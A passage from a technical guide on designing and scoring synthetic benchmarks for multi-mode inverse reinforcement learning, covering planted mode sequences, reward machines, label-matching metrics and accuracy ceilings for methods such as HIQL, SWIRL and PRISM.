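Results from 2025 show that robot models' near-perfect scores on LIBERO's original tasks did not predict their performance in the same simulator once Zhou and colleagues had moved the objects. There is therefore little reason to trust these standard scores as a guide to performance in a real kitchen.

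### When to retire a domain

The LIBERO scores also illustrate saturation. When the best methods all score close to the maximum, the remaining differences are mostly noise. If two models succeed 97.5% and 98.5% of the time over 500 attempts each, the standard error of that one-point difference is 0.9 points, so a second run could easily reverse their order. The last few failures may also come from the success check rather than the robot.

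When the reward is known, the designer can measure how far a method falls short of the optimal return. Held-out log-likelihood has a ceiling too, set by how random the demonstrator's choices are. A demonstrator that chooses between two options and takes its favourite 80% of the time has an average log-probability of $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 = -0.50$ per step, and no model that predicts each choice before seeing it can beat that on average. Zhu and colleagues could compare HIQL with the ceiling on their synthetic grid, and HIQL nearly reached it when given enough trajectories. Nobody knows how random the mice's choices are, so −0.65 might leave a lot of room for improvement or hardly any.

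A small change can often make a saturated domain harder. Sheng and colleagues' synthetic grid closely resembles the one Zhu and colleagues used, but its demonstrator is more likely to give up the more often it has run into barriers. HIQL cannot count those encounters, and it did worse than PRISM, though the gap in likelihood was small.

Replacing a domain also means that scores on the new version can't be compared with older ones. Gavenski and colleagues already say that the growing number of environments and metrics makes imitation methods hard to compare. A designer can reduce this problem by running the older methods again on the new version, which takes little compute for a grid but a lot for a robot simulator. The old version is still useful for checking new code, since a new method that fails on a grid everyone else has solved probably has a bug.

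## How is a domain built so that the behaviour mode is known at every step?

A program can act as the demonstrator and record its goal at every step, which gives the designer a complete mode sequence to grade against. With a real animal, nobody can look up when the goal changed, such as the moment a thirsty mouse stopped searching for water and turned for home. The program is easy to write, but it is harder to choose goals and a switching rule that make the mode sequence difficult yet possible to recover.

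### One mode per demonstration

In the simplest domains, the demonstrator picks one mode before starting and keeps it throughout, so one label per demonstration is enough. Zhu and colleagues describe a family of methods for this case that alternate between grouping whole demonstrations and inferring one reward for each group.

A domain whose modes are known can still have many of them. *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards* (Freymuth, Becker and Neumann, 2021) uses a task called Grid Walker, in which a point takes $d$ steps of equal length and chooses an angle for each. On an efficient path, every step goes either up or down, so there are $2^d$ efficient paths, or 32 with the five steps used in the paper. The sequence of directions, such as up, up, down, up, down, identifies the mode. The task makes it easy to detect methods that average conflicting demonstrations,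 because averaging an upward and a downward step gives a step straight ahead, which no efficient path contains.

Freymuth and colleagues train policies that mix ten Gaussian distributions. If each distribution covers one path, the policy misses at least 22 of the 32 modes, and the designer can check whether the learned reward also favours the missing ones. The reward learned by their own method did extend to paths outside the training policy. This matters because an obstacle may block the paths that the policy prefers.

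### Modes that switch within a demonstration

Ke and colleagues describe a demonstrator that can change its goal partway through with a hidden-mode Markov decision process. It has the states, actions, transition rule and discount factor of an ordinary Markov decision process, plus a finite set of modes $\mathcal{Z}$, a reward function $r_z$ for each mode $z$, and a rule for switching between modes. Each step then runs as follows:

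$$a_t \sim \pi_{z_t}(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad z_{t+1} \sim \text{switching rule}.$$

The learner receives the states and actions but not the modes. The three switching methods that researchers fitted to the labyrinth mice differ in what their switching rules can depend on.

| Method | The next mode can depend on |
|---|---|
| HIQL | the current mode only, through a fixed table $\Lambda(z' \mid z)$ |
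| SWIRL | the current mode and the current location |
| PRISM | everything the agent has done so far, summarised by a small recurrent network |

A demonstrator that never switches is the special case in which $\Lambda$ is the identity matrix.

All three methods also assume that the agent plans as if its current mode will last forever. They compute each mode's policy from that mode's reward alone, and Ke and colleagues generated their synthetic demonstrations the same way. A person who expects to be thirsty in ten minutes might stay near the kitchen, but these demonstrators never prepare for a later goal. Tests on them therefore can't show how well a method works for agents that plan for later goals.

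### A recipe

A designer can build a domain of this kind in six steps.

1. Write a reward function for each mode and compute each mode's policy.
2. Compare the policies cell by cell. They have to favour different actions in at least some of the cells that the demonstrator visits. If two rewards differ only by potential shaping, for example, their policies are identical and no learner could tell the modes apart.
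3. Choose the starting mode and the switching rule.
4. Simulate. At each step, the program draws an action from the active mode's policy, moves the agent and then applies the switching rule.
5. Store each action together with the mode that produced it. If the program stores the mode after applying the switching rule instead, the label is wrong at every switch, and a learner that gets the whole sequence right will lose marks there.
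6. Give the learner the states and actions only, and check that nothing else in the data gives the mode away.

The four-by-four board shows why comparing policies matters. If the demonstrator starts in the lower-left corner and the two modes have goals in the upper-right and lower-right corners, moving right along the bottom row is optimal for both goals, so the first three moves of a demonstration may give no evidence of which goal the agent has. If the goals are instead in opposite corners, every move towards one is a move away from the other.

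### Two grids with a planted mode sequence

Zhu and colleagues tested HIQL on a five-by-five grid with barriers in some cells. The agent starts in one corner, $(0,0)$, and has two policies. Under "goal" it heads for the opposite corner, $(4,4)$, and under "abandon" it heads back to the start. An action has the intended result 90% of the time and otherwise moves the agent in a random direction.

Every episode begins in goal mode. Whenever the agent runs into a barrier, it switches to the other policy with probability 0.3, so an agent that has given up can return to goal mode. The probability of being in goal mode is 0.7 after one barrier, $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$ after two and 0.53 after three, so by then the number of barriers is almost no help in predicting the mode. If the episode is still running at step 8, the agent adopts the abandon policy with probability 0.5. The episode ends when the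 agent reaches either corner. The data set has 1,024 demonstrations.

HIQL's table $\Lambda$ has one switching probability for the entire grid, so it can't represent a rule that applies only at barriers and at one particular step. This makes the test harder for HIQL than one that matched its model. But the grid also favours HIQL over its main rival, dynamic IRL, because the simulated agent changes its goal abruptly, while dynamic IRL, the older method, has rewards that change smoothly. Zhu and colleagues say that their switching rule is closer to a step than to a smooth change. They gave dynamic IRL a fair chance to adapt by varying its smoothness setting from 0.01 to 10.

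Opposite corners also make the labels easy to guess. A rule that labels each step "goal" if the move leads towards $(4,4)$ and "abandon" if it leads back would be right on most steps without any IRL, as long as the two policies usually follow their preferred moves. A designer who uses this grid should report the rule's accuracy, for the same reason that a reward of 1 in the best cell is a useful baseline on ordinary grids.

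The synthetic world that Ke and colleagues modelled on the labyrinth is another five-by-five grid, with one home cell and one water cell. In home mode, the agent gets a reward for being at home. In water mode, it gets a reward for entering the water cell and another for leaving it, but none for staying.

The agent becomes more likely to switch to home mode after visiting the water, and to water mode after returning home. Ke and colleagues describe this rule in words without giving probabilities, so anyone rebuilding the world exactly has to consult their code. They generated 200 demonstrations of 500 steps each. No two cells on this grid are more than eight moves apart, so a single demonstration can contain dozens of switches, whereas an episode in Zhu and colleagues' grid often ends after one or two.

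In this world, the switching rule depends on location and the reward depends on history. The designer could not tell from a single score which of these had made a method fail. Ke and colleagues therefore tested four versions of their method, with and without each kind of dependence.

### A hidden counter

Sheng and colleagues kept the five-by-five grid, the two corner goals and the 90% success rate, but replaced the fixed switching probability with a "frustration" counter, $c$. It starts at zero, goes up by one each time the agent meets a barrier, and returns to zero when the agent switches. The probability of switching is

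$$\min(0.15c,\; 0.9).$$

If the agent can switch only when it meets a barrier, as in the older grid, it meets 2.94 barriers per switch on average. A memoryless model can do no better than predict a switch at the average rate, with a probability of $1/2.94 \approx 0.34$ at every barrier. (The average rate is lower if many episodes end before the agent switches.) The table follows one agent through five barriers.

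| Barrier | Counter | True chance of a switch | Memoryless model | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.34 | carries on towards the far corner |
| 2 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.34 | carries on |
| 3 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.34 | carries on |
| 4 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.34 | gives up, and the counter returns to 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.34 | keeps heading back |

The true rule gives this sequence of decisions a probability of $0.85 \times 0.70 \times 0.55 \times 0.60 \times 0.85 \approx 0.17$. The memoryless model gives it $0.66^4 \times 0.34 \approx 0.06$. The model overestimates the chance of a switch at the first barrier and underestimates it at the fourth. More demonstrations would not correct these errors, because the agent may be in the same cell and mode at both barriers, and a memoryless model must then assign the same switch probability both times.

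The test is fair because the barriers stay in fixed cells and the learner receives the agent's whole path. A learner with memory can therefore count the encounters. It can't observe resets directly, but it can infer one when the agent turns around.

HIQL still trailed PRISM only slightly, probably because it can find a switch afterwards without having predicted it. It estimates the mode at each step from the whole demonstration, including later actions, and on a grid with opposite goals, one or two moves in the new direction are usually enough to identify the new mode. A counter would matter more if the two policies often chose the same action, because the learner would then have to rely on the switching rule.

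It is also unclear how much of PRISM's advantage comes from counting barriers. HIQL can't learn that switches happen at barriers. SWIRL could learn that, but not that switches become more likely with each barrier the agent meets. Sheng and colleagues compared PRISM on this grid with HIQL and three single-mode methods, but not with SWIRL, so PRISM may have won partly because its network could learn where switches happen. A second grid would separate the two explanations if it were the same except that the agent switched with a probability of 0.34 at every barrier, however many it had met. If PRISM's lead is the same size on both grids, the lead doesn't come from counting.

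Whether a switching rule "has memory" depends on what the designer counts as a mode. The probability stops rising at $c = 6$, so only seven counter values matter. Two goals times seven counter values give 14 hidden states, and switching among them depends only on the current hidden state and location. A learner with 14 modes could in principle represent the rule exactly, but it would have to discover that the modes fall into two groups of seven, with the same reward within each group. Past locations could instead be added to the state, but the number of states grows quickly. A record of the last four cells on this grid has $25^4 = 390{,}625$ possible values, and the relevant barrier may still lie further back.

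### What else to vary

A designer can vary four properties while keeping the rest of the domain fixed: memory, the number of modes, how much the modes' policies overlap, and how long the agent stays in each mode.

The existing switching grids hardly vary the number of modes. The synthetic worlds for HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM all have two, although researchers have used these methods to find up to five in real recordings. These worlds therefore can't show whether a method can find a third or fourth mode. A designer could also test how researchers choose the number of modes by planting two in synthetic data, fitting models with one to six, and checking whether the usual criterion selects two. Repeating the test with four planted modes would show whether the criterion is biased towards small numbers.

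A model also has more to learn when there are more modes. The table $\Lambda$ has two free probabilities with two modes and 20 with five. With five modes, each mode's reward also has to be inferred from a smaller share of the data.

Overlap and length of stay have to be considered together. If the agent leaves its current mode with a probability of 5% at each step, the average stay is 20 steps, and the odds against a switch are 19 to 1 before a learner looks at the next action. If the agent chooses between two actions, and one mode picks "left" 90% of the time and the other 10%, each action that fits the other mode shifts the odds in favour of a switch by a factor of 9. Two such actions in a row therefore make a switch more likely than not.

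If the modes instead pick "left" 60% and 40% of the time, each action changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and the agent often picks the action that fits the old mode better. On average, the logarithm of the odds moves by $0.2 \ln 1.5 \approx 0.08$ per step, and it has to move by $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$. That takes about 36 steps, and by then the agent has usually left the mode. No method could reliably find the switches in this domain, so a low score would not be evidence against a method.

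A constant chance of leaving also produces many very short stays. With an average of 20 steps, about one stay in ten lasts no more than two. Even a learner given the true rewards and switching rule would miss most of these, unless the policies barely overlap. A designer can avoid the problem by setting a minimum stay, but this adds a kind of memory, because the chance of switching then depends on how long the agent has been in the mode.

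### Reward machines

In some tasks, the agent's goal depends on what it has already done. An agent that has to bring coffee to an office must go first to the coffee machine and then to the office. Researchers describe such tasks with a reward machine, a small set of states with rules for moving between them. In a grid world, each cell has a label, such as "coffee" or "office". When the agent enters a cell, the label and the reward machine's current state together determine the reward and the reward machine's next state.

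Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, use a grid in which the agent delivers coffee and has to avoid decorations. Their machine for it has three states. A machine of that size could work like this, with the reward in brackets:

| Machine state | Enters "coffee" | Enters "office" | Enters "decoration" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | carrying (0) | no coffee (0) | finished (0) |
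| Carrying | carrying (0) | finished (1) | finished (0) |
| Finished | finished (0) | finished (0) | finished (0) |

Reaching the office gives a reward of 0 or 1 depending on an earlier event, so no reward function of the agent's location alone can describe the task. But if the state includes the location and the machine's state, the task becomes an ordinary Markov decision process and a computer can find the optimal policy exactly.

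The state of a reward machine is the behaviour mode, and the designer knows it at every step. The labels of the visited cells determine this state, so the designer can also reconstruct the mode sequence from the path afterwards. Random switching rules don't allow this, and they also limit how accurately a learner can identify the mode. A learner that has found the right reward machine can identify the mode correctly at every step.

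Reward machines also differ from hidden-mode processes in that the demonstrator plans across mode switches. On a coffee grid, it walks to the coffee machine, which gives no reward, because it will be rewarded later at the office. A method like HIQL would have to fit the same walk with a mode whose reward is at the coffee machine. It could match the designer's mode sequence perfectly and still recover rewards that differ from the planted ones, so a designer who uses such a domain to grade a hidden-mode method's rewards needs to allow for this.

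Topper and colleagues use two more worlds. In one, the agent has to reach a charging station while avoiding lava and water, and if it gets wet it has to find a towel before it can charge. The other is a coffee grid with two machines, where bringing weak coffee to the office gives a reward of 1 and bringing strong coffee gives 2. The reward machine for this grid has four states.

The towel task shows the risk of including a mode that occurs only after a mistake. If an agent never stepped into the water, it would never need the towel, and the "wet" mode would not appear in the demonstrations. Topper and colleagues' demonstrators are noisy, which probably reduces this risk. In any domain of this kind, the designer should count how often each mode occurs before hiding the labels.

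*Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz, 2022) uses an office grid with a sequence of tasks of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, the agent only has to reach a location D. The others are to deliver coffee, to deliver mail, to deliver both, and to patrol four locations in the order A, B, C, D. The tasks share a map and differ in the structure of the goal. To deliver both items, for example, the agent has to keep track of whether it has neither, only the coffee, only the mail or both. Two standard IRL methods without memory solved the easiest task and failed on the rest.

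Saqur and colleagues also stopped the environment from resetting when the agent completes a task or hits an obstacle, so the end of the episode doesn't reveal the goal. Their demonstrations come from a script, and they checked that each one is optimal by counting its steps.

Both groups hide the machine from the learner but supply the labels of the cells. This is a large hint, because the learner doesn't have to discover that the coffee machine matters and an ordinary stretch of corridor doesn't. Topper and colleagues also give their learner the number of machine states and the list of possible reward values. A designer can make the same grid much harder by withholding this information, without changing the demonstrations.

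Planted modes can also test methods that don't infer rewards. Sheng and colleagues mention CompILE, a 2019 method that cuts demonstrations into reusable skills. The designer can grade its cuts against the stored mode sequence in the same way, but can't use the planted rewards to score it.

### What a script leaves out

A scripted demonstrator switches modes completely between one step and the next, whereas a real animal or person may slow down, hesitate, or go halfway towards one goal while still considering another. During such a stretch, there may be no correct label for the active mode. A method tested only on abrupt switches could do badly there, and the researcher could not tell this from its scores on synthetic data.

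Scripts also tend to contain only the modes the designer thought of. When Zhu and colleagues fitted HIQL to mice choosing between two water spouts, they found a "disengaged" mode in which a mouse stayed with a spout that had just given water but chose at random after a failure. Few designers would think to script a mode in which the agent pursues its goal only some of the time.

The demonstrations in a synthetic grid also usually come from a single program, with the same consistency and the same switching rule throughout. Ten mice or ten robot operators would differ in both. Methods in this area often pool all the data, and the lack of individual differences makes the task unrealistically easy for those that do.

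A designer can put some of this variation back without losing the labels. The program can draw a value of $\beta$ and a chance of switching at random for each simulated individual and record both. A switch can also take several steps, during which the agent draws its action from the old policy with a probability that falls from 1 to 0. The program records that probability, instead of a single mode name, as the label for each of those steps. But the designer still has to guess how long real hesitation lasts and what it looks like.

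The alternative is to ask people to switch behaviour when a signal appears. The movements are then real, and the designer records the time of each signal, but the labels are no longer exact. If a person takes half a second to respond and the recording has ten steps per second, the five steps after each signal have the wrong label.

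## How is a recovered mode sequence scored against the true one?

A learner that finds two modes in a set of demonstrations labels them with numbers, not with the designer's names for them, such as "water" and "home". The numbering can change from one training run to the next, so the designer has to match each number to a true mode before counting mistakes.

Suppose a demonstration has 12 steps, the true modes are AAAABBBBAAAA, and the learner outputs 222221111222. The learner has found both switches, but each one step late.

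### Matching the labels

The first step is to count how often each label coincides with each mode.

| | Label 1 | Label 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mode A | 1 | 7 |
| Mode B | 3 | 1 |

Pairing label 2 with A and label 1 with B makes 10 steps correct, while the opposite pairing makes 2 correct. With five modes there are 120 possible pairings. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one pairing without trying them all.

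The designer must also choose whether to match labels once for the whole data set or separately for each demonstration. *Joint Visual-Temporal Embedding for Unsupervised Learning of Actions in Untrimmed Sequences* (2020), which cuts videos of activities such as cooking into steps, matches once over all videos of an activity. It notes that matching each video separately usually gives higher accuracy but lets the same label mean different things in different videos.

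Matching labels to modes separately for each demonstration can inflate scores a lot when demonstrations are short. If a learner labels each of 12 steps by tossing a coin, the better of the two pairings is right on 61% of steps on average. With a single pairing for 100 such demonstrations, the average falls to about 51%. The safest procedure is to choose the pairing on the training demonstrations and keep it for the test ones.

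### Five scores for twelve steps

Per-step accuracy is the share of steps at which the matched label is correct:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\left[\,m(\hat z_t) = z_t\,\right],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $z_t$ the true mode, $\hat z_t$ the learner's label and $m$ the pairing. The learner in the example scores 10/12, or 0.83. Always guessing A scores 8/12, so most of the 0.83 is available to a learner that has found nothing.

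Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much knowing the learner's label reduces the uncertainty about the true mode. It needs no matching. If $H$ is entropy and $I$ is mutual information,

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{I(Z;\hat Z)}{\tfrac12\left[H(Z) + H(\hat Z)\right]}.$$

Both sequences have 8 steps in one mode and 4 in the other, so each has an entropy of 0.64. Their mutual information is 0.20, which gives an NMI of 0.31. Always guessing A gives an NMI of 0.

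The adjusted Rand index (ARI) looks at pairs of steps and measures whether steps that share a true mode also share a label. The 12 steps form 66 pairs. The true modes put 34 of these pairs together, the learner's labels also put 34 together, and 24 pairs are together in both. By chance one would expect $34 \times 34/66 \approx 17.5$. The index rescales the count so that chance scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1:

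$$\text{ARI} = \frac{24 - 17.5}{34 - 17.5} \approx 0.39.$$

(If the two counts of 34 differed, their average would replace the 34 in the denominator.)

Boundary F1 measures how well the learner found the switches between modes. *Unsupervised Learning of Temporal Abstractions with Slot-based Transformers* (2022) defines precision as the share of predicted boundaries that match a true one, and recall as the share of true boundaries that the learner found. F1 is $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$. If the true switches are at steps 5 and 9 and the learner's are at steps 6 and 10, the exact F1 is 0. *CompILE* (2018), which cuts demonstrations into reusable skills, also allows a tolerance of one step, which raises the F1 in this example to 1.

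A tolerance makes sense when the true labels are slightly off, for example because people respond to a signal with a delay. But it has to be small compared with the time between switches. In the example, a switch could fall at any of 11 places, and six of them are within one step of a true switch, so with a one-step tolerance a boundary placed at random would count as correct more than half the time.

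*Learning Forward & Reverse Skills from a Single Unfinished Demonstration* (2026) reports F1 at three tolerances, which is better than reporting one because the choice of tolerance can make two methods look close or far apart. On 20 recordings of a robot arm, its own method scored 0.67, 0.92 and 0.98 at tolerances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 seconds, and an older method scored 0.60, 0.75 and 0.91. The lead was 0.17 at 0.5 seconds and 0.07 at the other two tolerances.

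The fifth score, EVD for each mode, measures whether the reward recovered for a mode leads to good behaviour under that mode's true reward. It uses the same pairing of labels and modes, and depends on the rewards as well as the sequence. Suppose the agent chooses between left and right at every step. Mode A gives a reward of 1 for left, mode B gives 1 for right, and the agent takes the rewarded option 90% of the time in both modes. One of the four steps labelled 1 really belongs to mode A. Over many demonstrations with this error, the agent goes right on only 70% of the steps labelled 1. A softmax policy fitted to these steps earns 0.7 per choice in mode B, where the demonstrator earns 0.9, so the loss is 0.2. In mode A the loss is 0.1.

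These losses compare softmax policies, as Zhu and colleagues do. EVD would not detect the contamination if it compared the optimal policy for each reward instead, because each learned reward still favours the correct side and both losses would be 0.

The table adds three other learners. The losses are for modes A and B in the left-or-right example.

| Learner's output | Accuracy | NMI | ARI | F1, exact | F1, one step | Loss in A, B |
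|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 222221111222 (late) | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0 | 1 | 0.10, 0.20 |
| 221211212222 (flickering) | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10, 0.20 |
| 222211113333 (split) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| 222222222222 (one mode) | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27, 0.53 |

The late learner and the flickering learner make very different mistakes but get the same accuracy, NMI, ARI and loss, because those scores depend only on how often each label coincides with each mode, not on the order of the steps. Exact F1 is higher for the flickering learner, since two of its six switches happen to be in the right places, while F1 with a tolerance is higher for the late learner. A designer who cares about when an animal switched modes should report F1 at more than one tolerance as well as accuracy.

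### Too many modes, too few, and rare ones

The split learner finds both switches exactly and recovers the rewards perfectly, but it gives the two stretches of A different labels. One-to-one matching pairs only one of these labels with A, so the learner's accuracy is 0.67, no better than always guessing A.

One remedy is to let several labels share a mode, which raises the split learner's accuracy to 1. But a learner can then raise its accuracy by using more labels, and one that gives every step its own label also scores 1, although it has learned nothing about the modes. That learner gets an NMI of 0.41, higher than the late learner's 0.31, but an ARI of 0. ARI is therefore safer than NMI when methods can use different numbers of labels, and the designer should always report how many labels each method used.

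Whether a split counts as a mistake also depends on how the designer defines a mode. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count different strategies for the same task as different modes where they apply. Under that definition, a learner that separates two routes to the same goal would be right, but on the grids with one reward per goal it would be splitting a mode.

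Mone and colleagues study demonstrations with one mode each, and test a method that assumes 3, 6 or 12 modes when the true number may differ. They argue that methods that learn the grouping and the rewards together are hard to diagnose, since an error in one can spread to the other. Their own method groups demonstrations by similarity of movement, then learns a reward for each group. They report that it produces better groupings and rewards than Ess-InfoGAIL and does not need the number of modes to be specified.

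When the mode sequence is planted, the designer can diagnose errors more directly by giving the true labels to the part of the method that learns the rewards. If the rewards are still wrong, the remaining errors do not come from the labels.

A learner can switch too often (over-segmentation) even with the right number of modes, as the flickering learner does. Zhu and colleagues criticise several Bayesian methods, which infer the number of modes from the data, for creating redundant modes and switching rapidly among them. A simple check is to subtract the true number of switches from the number found. *SparTa* (2026), which segments robot demonstrations, divides this difference by the labelled number, so a positive value means too many events. The flickering learner has six switches instead of two, so it scores +2.

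That score has to accompany F1, because a learner can find the right number of switches in the wrong places. In the robot-arm comparison, the older method always found the right number of segments but placed the boundaries less accurately than the newer one, which sometimes got the number wrong.

Extra segments in real recordings are not always errors. In the data for *SparTa*, many came from accidents that the method detected but the labels left out, such as a robot bumping into a cabinet door. In a scripted domain, the program records every switch, so an extra segment is an error.

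By contrast, missing a rare mode completely barely lowers most scores. Suppose that two modes are each active for 48.5% of the steps and a third, such as fetching a towel after getting wet, for 3%. A learner that labels the towel steps as one of the common modes has an accuracy of 0.97 and an NMI of 0.92. The designer can catch this by reporting the share of each mode's steps that the learner labelled correctly, which is 0 for the towel mode. These shares can also be averaged across modes. In the 12-step example, the late learner gets 7 of 8 steps right for A and 3 of 4 for B, an average of 0.81, while always guessing A averages 0.5.

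### The best possible score

No learner can always identify the mode correctly when different modes sometimes produce the same behaviour. An accuracy of 0.83 is excellent if the best possible score is 0.85, but mediocre if it is 0.99. In a synthetic domain, the designer can find the best possible score by using the true policies and switching rule to infer the modes from the demonstrations, and report it beside the learner's score.

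The calculation works forwards and backwards through a demonstration. For modes that switch according to a fixed table $\Lambda$, let $\alpha_t(z)$ be the probability of the actions up to step $t$ together with mode $z$ being active at $t$, leaving out the environment's own randomness, which is the same for every mode. Then

$$\alpha_t(z) = \pi_z(a_t \mid s_t)\sum_{z'} \Lambda(z \mid z')\,\alpha_{t-1}(z').$$

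Let $\beta_t(z)$ be the probability of all later actions if mode $z$ is active at $t$. The probability of each mode given the whole demonstration is proportional to $\alpha_t(z)\,\beta_t(z)$. Dropping $\beta_t$ gives the probability based only on the steps up to $t$. HIQL uses the full product, with its own estimates in place of the true policies and table. To find the accuracy ceiling, the designer uses the true policies and table and chooses the most probable mode at each step. No other rule that uses the same information has a higher expected accuracy, although a learner may beat the ceiling by luck on a small test set.

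Later actions can greatly change the estimate of which mode the agent was in at an earlier step. Suppose that mode A picks left 90% of the time, mode B picks right 90% of the time, both modes are equally likely at the start, and the agent switches modes with a probability of 5% per step. An observer sees left, left, right. From these three actions alone, the probability that the agent is in mode A at the third step is 61%. If the next two actions are both left, that probability rises to 96%, so the move to the right was probably a slip. If they are both right, it falls to 10%. An observer who had to decide at the third step would choose A in both cases and would notice the switch late in the second.

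On the four-by-four board, the gap between the two ceilings can be large. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be the upper-right or the lower-right corner, and the demonstrator starts in the lower left and always moves right first. An episode takes six moves if the goal is the upper corner and three if it is the lower one. The first three moves are the same either way, so a learner that uses only the past has to guess the goal during them. Over one episode of each kind, it labels half of these six ambiguous moves correctly, plus the three upward moves, for a ceiling of 6/9, or 67%. A learner that uses the whole episode can label every move correctly, because it sees whether the agent stopped in the lower corner or went up.

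The relevant ceiling depends on the use. Somebody who studies recordings after an experiment can use the whole trajectory, but a robot that has to respond to a person's current goal can't. Of the three switching methods, HIQL and SWIRL use the whole demonstration to label the test data, whereas PRISM estimates the mode at each step from only that step and earlier ones. A fair comparison of PRISM with HIQL would therefore need both ceilings.

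The score also depends on how mode probabilities are turned into labels. Ke and colleagues use the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the single most probable sequence of modes but may not give the best accuracy per step. For example, if a two-step demonstration has modes AA with probability 0.4, BA with 0.3 and BB with 0.3, Viterbi outputs AA, which gets 1.1 steps right on average. Choosing the most probable mode at each step gives BA, which gets 1.3 right. However, Viterbi never outputs a sequence that the switching rule forbids. A designer who scores a learner's Viterbi labels against a ceiling computed from step-by-step labels should expect a small gap even if the learner has found the true parameters.

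If the switching rule has memory, the designer first has to include that memory in a larger set of hidden states. In the frustration grid of Sheng and colleagues, the chance of a switch rises with each barrier. Fourteen states are enough there, one for each combination of goal and counter value. The forward and backward calculation then works as before, and the location determines when the counter goes up.

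### What SWIRL, HIQL and PRISM measured

All three methods were tested on synthetic grids where a program recorded the active mode, so their developers could have computed every score above, but they used very few of them.

Only Ke and colleagues scored the mode at each step. They held out 40 of their 200 demonstrations, or 20,000 steps, and measured the share of steps where the Viterbi label was correct. They show the results of ten runs as box plots and give no percentages in the text. The two versions of SWIRL whose switching depends on location, S-1 and S-2, recovered the segments accurately and consistently. The two with a fixed switching table, one of which is equivalent to HIQL, were less accurate and varied more between runs.

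The more likely reason for this difference is the location-dependent switching rule, which the simulated agent also followed. Ke and colleagues attribute the difference to the water reward, which depends on the previous location, but that doesn't fit their own comparison. S-1 ignores the previous location in its rewards and still found the segments, while I-2, which takes it into account but has a fixed switching table, did not do so reliably.

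Their results also show that a method can find the modes without finding the rewards. S-1 correctly identified when the agent was looking for water but not what it valued in that mode, and only S-2 recovered the rewards accurately. A version of S-2 without a transition table reached a correlation of 0.737 with the true rewards. Shaping can distort such correlations, so 0.737 is hard to judge without a policy trained on the recovered rewards.

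S-2 labelled the modes with high accuracy when Ke and colleagues scrambled less than 10% of the training data, but its accuracy dropped when they scrambled more than 30%. They left the test demonstrations unchanged, so the best achievable accuracy stayed the same, and the drop reflects worse learning rather than a harder inference problem. This is a good design, but without knowing the best achievable accuracy, we can't tell how much room S-2 had to improve on clean data.

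Zhu and colleagues compared HIQL's modes with the true modes only on average over all 1,024 demonstrations. For each time step, they plotted the mean probability that HIQL gave to the abandon mode, and they say it matched the true curve exactly. Dynamic IRL overestimated this probability at first and underestimated it after step 8.

A learner can match the average without identifying which mode each demonstrator is in. If 40% of the demonstrators have given up by a certain step, a learner that gives every demonstrator a 0.4 probability of having given up matches the average exactly, but its best guess ("goal" for all of them) is right only 60% of the time. HIQL probably did better than this, since two opposite goals are easy to distinguish, but we can't confirm this from the plot. Zhu and colleagues also plotted the curve from the best cross-validation fold, and for each fit they kept whichever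 of ten starting points gave the highest likelihood on the test set, so the plot shows HIQL at its best.

HIQL and dynamic IRL were compared by their value difference for each mode, where lower is better, after each inferred mode was matched to the true mode that fitted best. HIQL scored 5.58 for the goal mode and 6.39 for the abandon mode. Dynamic IRL scored 2.97 for the goal mode with its best smoothness setting but did poorly on the abandon mode.

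Sheng and colleagues give even less evidence about PRISM's modes. They plot the mode probabilities for one "representative trajectory" above the hidden frustration counter and observe that PRISM switches sharply after repeated encounters with barriers, but they do not score the modes across the 1,024 demonstrations. The other evidence on this grid is the held-out log-likelihood, which is slightly better for PRISM than for HIQL, and the value errors reported below.

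| Method | Modes | Error, goal | Error, abandon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2 | 2.40 ± 0.37 | 5.60 ± 0.45 |
| HIQL | 2 | 2.51 ± 0.13 | 6.12 ± 0.38 |
| IAVI | 1 | 2.06 ± 0.02 | 6.74 ± 0.00 |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | 1 | 5.32 ± 0.00 | 6.67 ± 0.00 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 1 | 6.61 ± 0.00 | 6.76 ± 0.00 |

IAVI, which PRISM uses to compute the reward for each mode, is here applied to all the data at once. It is the single-mode method that beats PRISM on the goal reward. For the abandon reward, PRISM reduces IAVI's error by 17% and HIQL reduces it by 9%, so knowing that there were two goals helped, but most of the error remains. Sheng and colleagues say that PRISM's recovered values closely match the true ones under both modes, which seems generous for the abandon mode. PRISM's lead over HIQL is within the variation between folds for the goal mode (0.11) but slightly larger than it for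 the abandon mode (0.52).

These errors are not comparable with those of Zhu and colleagues. Zhu's measure averages squared differences in value over the states, while Sheng's table appears to average absolute differences, and the grids have different switching rules. HIQL's errors of 5.58 in one paper and 2.51 in the other therefore don't show that the method has improved.

The single trajectory is poor evidence that PRISM recovers the modes, and especially that it has learned to count barriers. HIQL can recognise the agent's turn without memory, so it would probably show a switch after several barriers too. PRISM also treats the steps as independent once the network has produced its output, and on this grid Sheng and colleagues turned off the penalties that discourage rapid switching. A single trajectory can't show how often PRISM flickers between modes. The program that generated the data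 had to know the active mode, so computing the missing per-step accuracy and boundary F1 would have taken almost no extra work. Those scores for PRISM and HIQL, next to the ceiling, would show whether PRISM's memory helped it find the switches.

### Good predictions from the wrong modes

Log-likelihood can't replace these scores, because a model can predict every action and still get the modes wrong. Suppose an agent on a ring of four cells can only move clockwise or stay. Its goal is cell 3 in mode A and cell 1 in mode B, and it switches modes as soon as it reaches the current goal. It moves clockwise in both modes, so a model with only one mode can predict every action.

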